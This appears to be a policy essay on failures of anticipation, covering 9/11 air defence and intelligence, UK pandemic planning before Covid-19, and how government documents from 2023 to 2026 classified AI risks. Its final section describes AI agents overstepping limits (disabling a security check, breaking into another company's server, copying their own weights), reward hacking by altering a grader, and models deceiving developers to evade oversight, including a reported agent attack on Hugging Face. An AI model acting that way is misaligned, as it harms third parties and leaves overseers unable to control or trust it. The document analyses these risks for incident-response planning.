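Some people did depart from routine. Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United, decided on his own to warn his flights about cockpit intruders. His message reached United 93 four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it. At the FAA's command centre, Ben Sliney gave an unprecedented order for every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 planes did so without incident.

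### Scenarios that officials had considered

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, lists imagination first among four kinds of failure, followed by policy, capabilities and management. "Failure of imagination" became the report's best-known phrase, although the chapter gives many examples of officials who had imagined similar attacks.

In 1995 a captured terrorist told the Philippine police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. Three years later Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on counterterrorism, ran an exercise in which terrorists seized a business jet in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. NORAD also held exercises in which aircraft were used as weapons, but the aircraft came from overseas, so its officers would have time to identify them and send up fighters. One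 planner proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. NORAD dropped the idea early on as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

That last decision looks like a deliberate priority, since someone named the danger and ranked it below another. The use of planes from overseas in the exercises is better evidence of routine. In the 1990s, supporters of continental air defence tried to save the alert bases from closure by arguing that they were needed against new threats such as terrorists and drug smugglers. These supporters had strong reason to describe a threat from within the country, yet the exercises still had the planes arriving from abroad, as Soviet bombers would have done.

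In August 1999 the FAA's own intelligence office said that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, might attempt a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts thought it unlikely because it would give him no chance to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison. Like Kent's analysts in 1962, they were reasoning about what an opponent wanted. They also had evidence for the older picture of hijacking as a way to bargain, because a briefing for President Clinton in December 1998 had reported a possible al-Qaeda hijacking to free Rahman. But al-Qaeda had already used suicide bombers in trucks, so a suicide attack by plane would have been only a small change from its known methods.

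The Commission therefore asks for a specific method rather than imagination alone. American intelligence had developed one for anticipating surprise attacks after Pearl Harbor, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. Analysts would work out how an enemy might attack, list the warning signs of each plan, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences against the worst possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center used this method for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks but never for attacks using aircraft. The Commission believes that if it had, analysts would soon have seen that such a plot needed a suicide attacker able to fly a large jet, and flight training would have become a warning sign. In August 2001 the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about Zacarias Moussaoui, whom agents had arrested in Minnesota, but it had no effect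 on the warning system.

The method was a Cold War procedure, and the Commission criticised the agencies for not applying it to the new enemy. This complicates the idea that Cold War habits blinded them. An old routine may help with a new threat if someone judges the threat serious enough to use it.

### Zegart's count of reforms

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart studied why the intelligence agencies had changed so little after the Soviet Union collapsed. She defined adaptation as large changes that improve an organization's fit with its surroundings. She examined twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, by commissions, government bodies and think tanks. Of their 514 recommendations, 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. She traced what had become of each before the attacks.

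| Outcome by 11 September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successes only called for further study. Zegart argues that ignorance of the threat cannot explain the inaction. The director of central intelligence named terrorism a significant danger in every annual public assessment from 1994. The FBI made terrorism a top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6 per cent of its staff worked on it.

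There is evidence that agencies did adapt. Spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled in the 1990s. The Soviet Union took up 58 per cent of intelligence resources in 1980, while its successor states and related subjects took up 13 per cent by 1993. Zegart replies that change counts as adaptation only if it keeps pace with the threat. The distinction is fair, but almost any agency will seem to have changed too slowly after a disaster.

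Her count is useful because the recommendations were made before the disaster, but it gives a minor change in personnel rules the same weight as a restructuring of the whole system. The studies also disagreed at times, with nine recommending more intelligence from human sources and one recommending less. The count would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of such recommendations governments usually adopt. If the usual share is about 10 per cent, the agencies may have been no slower than other parts of government.

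Zegart attributes the failure to resistance inside organizations, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and a divided system of government that makes legislation difficult. Only the first resembles Allison's Model II, so her explanation is only partly about routine. *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* praises the book but notes that not all experts accept that organizations were the main cause.

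Clarke put more weight on leaders. In December 1999, when officials expected attacks around the new year, the national security adviser met senior colleagues every day, and a customs inspector stopped Ahmed Ressam, an al-Qaeda-trained bomber, before he could reach Los Angeles airport. Clarke thought that similar meetings in the summer of 2001 would have brought out what FBI agents already knew. Zegart points out that the inspector was not on any special alert and acted on her training and experience. Still, the agencies could depart from their routines for a month when the whole country was on edge. The Commission found that information flowed unusually widely in those weeks, and that the government relaxed afterwards.

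In the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, published twenty years after the attacks, Zegart described the intelligence agencies as "hardwired to fight a different enemy". The description fits NORAD, whose exercises focused on threats from abroad, better than it fits those agencies, which had moved most of their resources away from the Soviet Union. Her study of the CIA and the FBI can help explain why nobody broke up the plot, but it explains little about why the air defences failed that morning.

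### The objection from hindsight

Richard Posner, a federal judge, thought the Commission had inferred too much from the outcome. In his New York Times review, quoted in *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he conceded that hindsight makes missed opportunities easy to find, but argued that it is a leap to conclude from them that the system had faults that reform can correct. Bad luck, the enemy's skill and an almost unlimited number of targets might explain the failure just as well. According to Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, Posner later concluded that governments had probably already reached the limits of what they could do to prevent such attacks, and that reforms might solve some problems while making others worse.

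The political scientist Richard Betts had argued since the 1970s that surprise recurs because evidence is ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. Shortly after the attacks he wrote that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures". Clarke's testimony about the volume of warnings supports Betts's argument. He said that reports of terrorist threats numbered in the tens or even hundreds of thousands, and that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among them.

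Zegart replied in a blog post, *9/11* (2007), that she had relied on what people wrote before the attacks. Of the 340 recommendations, 84 per cent concerned four problems: sharing information, working together, setting priorities and recruiting human sources. Later inquiries found the same weaknesses. This is a good answer to the charge that she saw the defects only in hindsight, but it does not prove that fixing them would have stopped the plot. The Commission doubted that putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would have been enough, since al-Qaeda had replaced other men who failed to enter the country.

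Some defects in air defence had nothing to do with predicting this particular plot. At Clarke's exercise in 1998, Pentagon officials said they could send fighters from Langley but would have to ask the president for rules on when to shoot, and that no mechanism existed for doing so. The exercise ended without a solution. A procedure for reaching the president quickly would have required few resources, and would have been as useful against a stolen business jet as against hijacked airliners.

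The vice president gave the authorization to shoot down hijacked planes between 10:10 and 10:15, and it reached the Northeast Sector at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. A faster procedure could not have saved the World Trade Center, since the Otis fighters took off too late for the first plane and the military had no warning of the second. It could have mattered for United 93, which would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not fought the hijackers. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot it down, but shortly after 10:10 the sector had told the pilots of the only fighters over Washington that they did not have clearance to shoot.

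## British influenza plans and Covid-19

NORAD's planners had left a hijacked airliner out of an exercise because they thought it unrealistic, but British officials took the danger of a pandemic seriously. From 2005 they described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country might face, and they wrote a national strategy for it and rehearsed their response. In late December 2019, a cluster of pneumonia cases caused by a new coronavirus appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan. By June 2023, official figures linked the disease it causes, Covid-19, to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK.

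"The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic," wrote Hallett (2024), chair of the public inquiry into Covid-19, in its first report, *Module 1*. The phrase suggests that officials had picked the wrong virus. The report's evidence also indicates that they had planned how to treat the sick and manage the deaths but had given little thought to stopping the disease from spreading. That mistake would have mattered in an influenza pandemic too.

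### One large scenario and one small one

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, kept the government's classified list of possible emergencies, the National Risk Assessment. In 2019 it merged that list with another to form the National Security Risk Assessment. For each group of risks, officials described a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible emergency to plan for.

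Two such scenarios covered human infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza, but only on the scale of a high consequence infectious disease. Britain uses that term for a rare and often deadly infection, such as Ebola, that needs specialist treatment. "Casualties" in the table means harm short of death.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
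|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% (30 million) | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 assessment, influenza kills about 4,100 times as many people as the emerging disease. Officials had no scenario for anything in between.

The Department of Health based the smaller scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002–03 and killed 774. The 2014 and 2019 figures describe an outbreak about a quarter of that size, all in the UK. In February 2013 the department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called such an event likely but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. This left open the possibility of a much larger outbreak, but nobody wrote a scenario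 for one.

The figures for the two diseases are also less comparable than they look. For influenza, officials estimated the deaths that would occur without any response, because they thought the effect of countermeasures was too hard to predict. For the emerging disease, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would bring the outbreak under control. Because earlier assessments gave similar figures, the inquiry inferred that they had made the same assumption. The assessments therefore covered a small outbreak controlled by tracing and a very large one with no countermeasures, but not a coronavirus that would spread as widely as influenza unless staff traced thousands of contacts.

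### A strategy for coping

The UK's only strategy for a pandemic dated from 2011. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of the sick would die. For a population of 67 million, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The planners thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK, and they did not expect local measures to buy time. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and would rely on them to follow its advice voluntarily, with legal compulsion as a last resort. The strategy did not mention suppression, which means restricting contact between people so severely that infections fall.

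Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming the doctrine, since he had been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said he "half" agreed, because a government also needs a practical plan for when all else fails.

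The two scenarios strongly influenced what agencies built. Duncan Selbie ran Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracking infections. He said that for high consequence diseases it expected to test a few hundred people, which it called "large scale". In an influenza pandemic it would test only for surveillance and research. Nobody had asked it to plan for mass testing or mass contact tracing in either scenario. NHS England's treatment centres for dangerous airborne infections had eight beds in all. Emma Reed, who took charge of emergency preparedness at the health department in February 2018, said that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

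Stockpiles fitted the strategy better, since hospital staff need protective equipment however many people fall ill. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, maintained that the country never ran out in 2020, although some places ran short or had to use the wrong equipment. Hancock blamed the difficulty of getting supplies out of storage quickly.

Officials also had written assurance that someone had planned for the smaller scenario, because risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, obtaining only an interim SARS plan from 2003 and an internal plan from 2014 for a related disease, both written by public health agencies. Readers of the risk assessments would have had little reason to ask whether anyone was ready for a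 coronavirus.

In the first half of February 2020, according to the article *COVID*, planners applied the lessons of their influenza exercises and assumed that in the worst case 80 per cent of the population could catch the new virus, half of them with symptoms. Hallett puts the share of infected people who die at between 0.67 and 1.18 per cent. On those figures, an unchecked epidemic would have killed roughly 360,000 to 630,000 people, fewer than in the influenza scenario. The planners had therefore envisaged a large enough disaster but had few ways to reduce its scale.

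On 23 March the government ordered people to stay at home. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse described lockdown as "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". There were no guidelines on when to impose it and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Four years earlier, in February 2016, government health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in Exercise Alice. MERS is also caused by a coronavirus, and has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts.

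The participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people and checked travellers' temperatures. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary, what the law allowed, and whether hotels could house people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a MERS test with a plan to expand capacity, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign these actions but did not. It partly carried out some of them but never produced the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. It also suspended a project on East Asian quarantine methods in a "workload prioritisation exercise" and had not resumed it by 2020.

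Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people spending three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organizers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus at the start. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, many of them about coping with the pandemic's effects. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand enough, and organizations had planned separately. The exercise report concluded that British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

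In February 2017, ministers on a committee of the National Security Council went beyond the issues covered in the exercise. They agreed that the government should plan for pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work. Two months later, the board's work plan covered hospital care, social care, staff absence, excess deaths and a draft emergency law, but none of the ministers' three requests.

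This is the clearest sign of routine in the case, and it fits Allison's Model II. When ministers asked for something new, officials planned more of what they already knew how to do. The ministers were partly responsible too, because their committee never met again and so could not have noticed the omission. The board drafted the law and did some of the work on excess deaths, but it held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

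According to the inquiry, nobody in the health department or Public Health England compared the two exercises and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Alice had included the right measures, but for only 50 patients, and Cygnus, which was on the right scale, had left them out. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help people in quarantine, learned of Alice only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry.

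### What South Korea had practised

South Korea's MERS outbreak began in May 2015, when an infected person came home from the Middle East and the virus spread through hospitals and clinics. In response, the country added isolation beds in hospitals and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with Covid-19. Taiwan, drawing on its experience of SARS, also expanded testing rapidly, restricted travel early and required quarantine for people who might have been exposed.

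Much of this account comes from Hunt, who ran the British health department from 2012 to 2018 and was looking back on what it had missed. But the department reached a similar view in September 2020, acknowledging that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood Asian responses better. Wormald thought the key difference was that South Korea could contain a dangerous infection at a much larger scale before it had to give up.

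British officials had some of the same lessons in writing. An exercise in 2003 drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine and spare hospital capacity. A 2005 review of SARS by the Health Protection Agency found that such basic measures had controlled large outbreaks abroad without a vaccine or a rapid test. But the UK itself had only one confirmed SARS infection, and nobody caught the disease from that patient. Its next big test was the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, which was mild and turned out better than expected. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of swine flu when they should have consulted the plans. Both their memories and the written plans were therefore about influenza.

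The South Korean precedent helped because MERS was similar enough to Covid-19. Both are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses, and contact tracing can slow both, but many people caught Covid-19 without symptoms, which doctors had not at first seen with MERS. South Korean officials had prepared thoroughly for a repeat of their last outbreak, as French officers before 1940 had prepared for a repeat of their last war. The South Koreans had no special foresight about 2020, but the next outbreak was similar enough to the last for their preparation to work. If the new disease had been an influenza that spread too fast for contact tracing, South Korea's laboratories would still have been useful, but the British plans would have compared much better.

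### Groupthink, money and Brexit

Hallett writes in her summary that the scientific advice to ministers "was often undermined by 'groupthink'". The psychologist Irving Janis made the term popular in the 1970s to describe what happens when members of a group value agreement so much that they stop voicing doubts. Some of the testimony fits this description. Sally Davies, chief medical officer for England from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. Oliver Letwin, a minister responsible for resilience, later thought he should have asked whether the experts were answering the right questions.

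The inquiry's list of defects in the advice is more cautious than the summary and records only that groupthink "may have" affected it. Several people had voiced doubts. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". Participants in Alice asked for a quarantine plan, and ministers asked for radical measures. People put these doubts in writing, but no office had the job of acting on them. Groupthink was therefore probably not the main cause, since it should have left little trace of such doubts.

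The organizational explanation accounts for this better than groupthink does. Influenza and high consequence diseases had separate programmes, each with its own plans, and Wormald said they ran "in parallel". Scientific committees generally answered the specific questions that officials sent them, so an influenza adviser could give excellent advice for years without anyone asking about a coronavirus pandemic. Groupthink may have played a part inside some committees, but it cannot explain why a recommendation from one programme failed to reach the other.

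A shortage of money explains other weaknesses. Davies said the health service had been running at full capacity every winter for more than a decade, which left little room for extra patients in an emergency. Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said the secretariat lacked the staff to prepare several scenarios for each risk. Her evidence suggests that this limit was at least partly a deliberate choice about resources. But a briefing paper on South Korea would have cost very little, and the split between the two scenarios already existed in 2014.

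Planning for Brexit took staff away from pandemic work. Operation Yellowhammer, the preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, led officials across the UK to pause projects in 2018 and 2019. But the influenza board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018, and the inquiry concluded that it would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer. Ministers argued that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. More importantly, the paused work was mostly about influenza. If the board had completed its whole plan, the country would have had more social care capacity and a better legal framework, but still no system for large-scale testing and tracing.

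There is little evidence that anyone chose the influenza label for political gain. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, led by different parties, all adopted the 2011 strategy. This is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it seems, because they largely copied London's risk assessment. In Scotland, officials replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

### The defence of planning for influenza

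Influenza was a sensible first choice. It caused every respiratory pandemic of the twentieth century, including the one of 1918–20, which killed about 228,000 people in the UK. Hancock's first briefing as health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent in any year, or about 26 per cent over a decade. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health. The inquiry accepts this and still regards influenza as the biggest predictable risk. When the report came out in July 2024, the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser called for an overhaul of preparedness in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*. He cited a new strain of bird flu spreading among dairy cows as one current danger.

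Hammond argued that a government cannot plan for everything, and that the British system depended on building capabilities and adapting them quickly. Officials summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". According to the strategy, services could adapt its plans to an outbreak of SARS. This was reasonable for hospital beds and protective equipment, but Britain had no national testing system to adapt.

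Some witnesses described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected this because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. In 2018 the World Health Organization had also added "Disease X", a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease, to its list of research priorities. An earlier pandemic, the "Russian flu" of 1889–94, killed about 132,000 people in the UK, and Hallett's table of past outbreaks lists its cause as either influenza or a coronavirus.

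A broader category was therefore available before 2020, and it would probably have led someone to ask about laboratories and contact tracers. Its effect on the number of deaths is much harder to judge. The inquiry states that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises, but it does not estimate how many lives this would have saved. The likelihood of influenza also justified planning for that virus, but it doesn't explain why the planners gave so little thought to limiting a pandemic that they expected to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

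### Changes since 2020

The government began to widen its plans before the inquiry opened. In July 2021 it replaced the influenza board with a Pandemic Diseases Capabilities Board, which covers a broader range of pandemics. In October 2021 it created the UK Health Security Agency as a permanent body to prepare for and respond to health emergencies. Wormald said his department had been "overreliant on plans" and now thought more about capabilities that staff could combine to suit a particular disease.

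Officials also rewrote the scenario. In the 2022 National Security Risk Assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, the pandemic entry describes any new pathogen with a high rate of infection, rather than influenza specifically, without assuming how it spreads. The scenario therefore now covers diseases like Covid-19. But the worst case is still an "unmitigated" pandemic, so the entry again estimates the harm before any attempt to reduce it. In August 2023 the government published a new edition of the public National Risk Register, which also mentions AI.

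The 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised regular exercises and a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor dangers as they emerge. The inquiry welcomed these plans but objected that the strategy lacked deadlines. An official had told it that a wider programme to improve resilience came with no new money. When the inquiry reported in July 2024, the government had still not replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. Hallett recommended a new strategy for all major emergencies, to be fully reassessed at least every three years, and a national pandemic exercise at least as often.

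The UK Government (2025) presented Parliament with its formal response on 16 January 2025. In March 2026, the UK Government (2026) responded to the inquiry's second report, on decisions made during the crisis, and broadly agreed with its recommendations.

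## How official documents classified AI danger, 2023 to mid-2026

The British risk register of August 2023 listed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a slow, long-term problem, and included no worst-case scenario for it. Its examples of harm were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. Over the next three years, officials in several countries published fuller lists, which show the AI dangers that agencies had named before the incidents of mid-2026.

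Most of the dangers fall under four headings. People may use AI to carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation or develop weapons. An attacker may target an AI system itself, for example by stealing or corrupting it. The system may fail by accident. Or it may take an action that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take.

It is sometimes hard to tell an uninstructed action from an accident. A program that misreads a gauge has failed. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps using other software, can complete its task by doing something nobody asked for. For example, an operator might ask an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent might switch off a security check that was slowing the program down. An engineer might reasonably call both cases malfunctions, but emergency responders have more reason to separate them, because the agent may still be acting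 when they arrive.

### Three categories for critical infrastructure

In December 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gave other agencies a list of AI risks to power, water, food and other essential services. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the list's three categories as "attacks using AI", "attacks targeting AI systems" and "failures in AI design and implementation". The third category included deficiencies that cause "malfunctions or unintended behavior".

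DHS used the same categories in its guidelines for infrastructure owners in April 2024. It used them again in a voluntary framework later that year, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The guidelines touched on systems acting by themselves, but in a category about poor engineering. IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists "autonomy" among the common design failures the guidelines describe.

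These categories suited the AI that infrastructure operators were using. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that most of this AI was predictive, and that it mainly supported work that was already partly automated. A program that forecasts electricity demand can do little that is unexpected. The agencies overseeing each sector consistently thought that adversaries might use AI to improve their existing cyber techniques. Many of the agencies' proposed remedies were also familiar, such as incident planning, staff training and checks on suppliers, but they also proposed human oversight of automated processes.

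It is less clear that anyone compared uninstructed action with the other dangers and decided it mattered less. GAO examined 17 risk assessments that nine agencies prepared under a 90-day deadline. Only one estimated how likely its risks were, and none measured both likelihood and harm. Agencies could hardly have ranked AI risks without estimating their size. Someone at CISA may have compared the dangers when writing the categories, but the agencies that used those categories did not make their own comparison.

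### Threat assessments

Threat assessments mostly describe what enemies might do, so they present AI as an enemy's tool. DHS's Homeland Threat Assessment of September 2023 focused on foreign influence campaigns using synthetic text and images, and on faster cyberattacks.

In its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) put AI beside quantum computing under the heading "Technological Challenges". According to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, this was the first time the U.S. assessment had a separate section on technology. BISI interprets the change as a sign that Washington saw technology as a contest between states.

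Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to a House committee on 19 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that humans must remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She then turned to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Her example of AI in cyber operations also involved human attackers, who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services and religious institutions.

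The sentence shows that the idea of AI acting without instructions had reached the top of American intelligence four months before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But one sentence in a long statement is weak evidence of what the agencies were doing.

### From playbooks to doctrine

CISA published a playbook for AI cybersecurity incidents in January 2025. To prepare, it ran two exercises with companies and foreign partners, which were meant to gather information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook still defined an incident fairly conventionally, as an occurrence that, "without lawful authority", endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or creates, or of the information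 stored on them. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote this definition in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The AI system is therefore what responders have to protect. The definition clearly covers a spy stealing a model, but it is much less clear whether it covers an AI agent breaking into an unrelated company's network, because that network is not part of the AI system.

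The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) reproduces the broader general definition in American law, from a 2014 statute. That definition covers danger to any information system and violations of security policy, and it doesn't require an attacker. The company could report the agent's break-in as a cybersecurity incident before anyone knew the cause. The agent's developer might have to record an incident too, if the agent had broken the developer's own rules. The old category could therefore include many uninstructed actions, but responders would not learn from the label that a machine had started the trouble or that the machine's developer might be able to stop it.

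The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) argues that cyber arrangements would bring the wrong people together when a model evades its operator and copies itself, because "the harm stems from autonomous behaviour, not a compromised system". This is persuasive if the model spreads through computers it has permission to use, but weaker if it breaks into one, because the victim then has a compromised system and needs ordinary cyber specialists. The developer also needs people who understand the model, and responders must get the two groups talking quickly.

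The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to incorporate AI into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon). It asked them to prepare for cases where "systems fail" and disrupt critical services. NIST was to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams, including the "fly-away kits" they carry to emergencies. Elsewhere the plan supported research on controlling AI systems, but its passage on emergencies did not mention the problem of control.

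Allison's Model II predicts this kind of instruction, but it was also a reasonable choice. Response teams already had staff, contacts and legal powers that a new AI emergency service would have needed years to acquire. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepted the plan as a foundation but found gaps in its coverage and uncertainty about who had authority to do what. It recommended that AI companies help revise CISA's playbooks, that government and industry rehearse together, and that someone review each incident afterwards.

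### Victim, deceiver and force-multiplier

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. One speaker, the NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson, discussed updates to Special Publication 800-61, the institute's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. The guide succeeded a manual from 1991 and had reached its latest revision in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, listed the roles that AI can play in an incident:

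- A "victim or target".
- A "deceiver", which serves an attacker by writing better phishing messages, or a defender by acting as a honeypot, a decoy that lures intruders.
- A "force-multiplier", which serves an attacker as an "autonomous campaign executor", or a defender by detecting intrusions.

Nelson noted that the victim's role met the definition in CISA's playbook and the deceiver's did not, so he had already gone beyond the playbook. But in every role on his list except the victim's, the AI system serves somebody. Even the "autonomous campaign executor" carries out an attack that a person wants.

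An agent might break into another company's server while working on a legitimate task. In that case, nobody has attacked the agent, it may not have deceived anyone, and it has not multiplied an attacker's force, because there is no attacker. A responder using Nelson's list would probably choose "autonomous campaign executor" and start looking for the person behind the campaign.

Nelson's three slides show only part of NIST's view of AI. He was discussing possible changes to a cybersecurity guide, and most of his points were notes or questions. Raunak and Cihon had opened the same workshop with a broader scheme that separated "AI as the object" of an attack from "AI as the subject", which covered harm from misuse or malfunction. Under malfunction they listed hallucinations (confident false statements) and sycophancy (a model encouraging a user's delusions). They also listed "reward hacking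 and specification gaming", in which a system earns a high score or follows its instructions literally in a way its designers did not intend.

Reward hacking can be a fully uninstructed action, as when an agent alters the program that grades its work. Raunak and Cihon therefore included such actions in their classification, but grouped them with errors that call for a different response. A developer can usually correct a hallucination in a later version of the model, but an agent that is changing files it shouldn't touch has to be stopped first.

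NIST planned two kinds of guidance, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and the other on harm from misuse and malfunction. Neither fits well when an AI agent malfunctions and breaks into a company. The victim needs cybersecurity advice, but the planned cybersecurity guidance covered attacks on AI. British pandemic planning had also been split between two programmes, and lessons from one had failed to reach the other.

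In May 2026 NIST still had time to avoid this. Its invitation described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk", and the programme included a panel on responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents". One panellist came from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked two months later.

Nelson's slides also included the question "What example incidents motivate new 800-61 guidance?" Anyone who maintains a manual for thousands of organizations should ask this, because a procedure for an imaginary problem may waste everyone's time. But waiting for examples means that the first organizations to face a new problem will have no procedure for it.

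### Who named uninstructed action

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had named the danger much earlier. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order's definition of the powerful models whose developers had to report to the government. The definition gave three examples of serious risk: making it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

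The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and its examples include a model copying out its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Under the code, a model's uninstructed action can therefore be a cybersecurity breach even if there is no human intruder.

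California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Another is a loss of control that causes death or injury. An agent that broke into a company and copied its files, without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, might not meet either definition.

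The Japan AI Safety Institute's January 2026 paper rethought incident response more than the American playbook did. It defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards "in unexpected ways", beyond what society or an organization will tolerate. The institute expects many such incidents to look like cybersecurity incidents until later analysis reveals the AI cause.

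It then explains why NIST's guide is not enough. Responders normally work from logs that designers chose in advance, but an agent's decisions may be spread over several models and outside services that left no useful record. Responders contain ordinary incidents by isolating a device, server or account. With an agent it is harder to know what to isolate, so a company may shut down far more than it needs to. The institute wants designers to build in better records and finer controls from the start.

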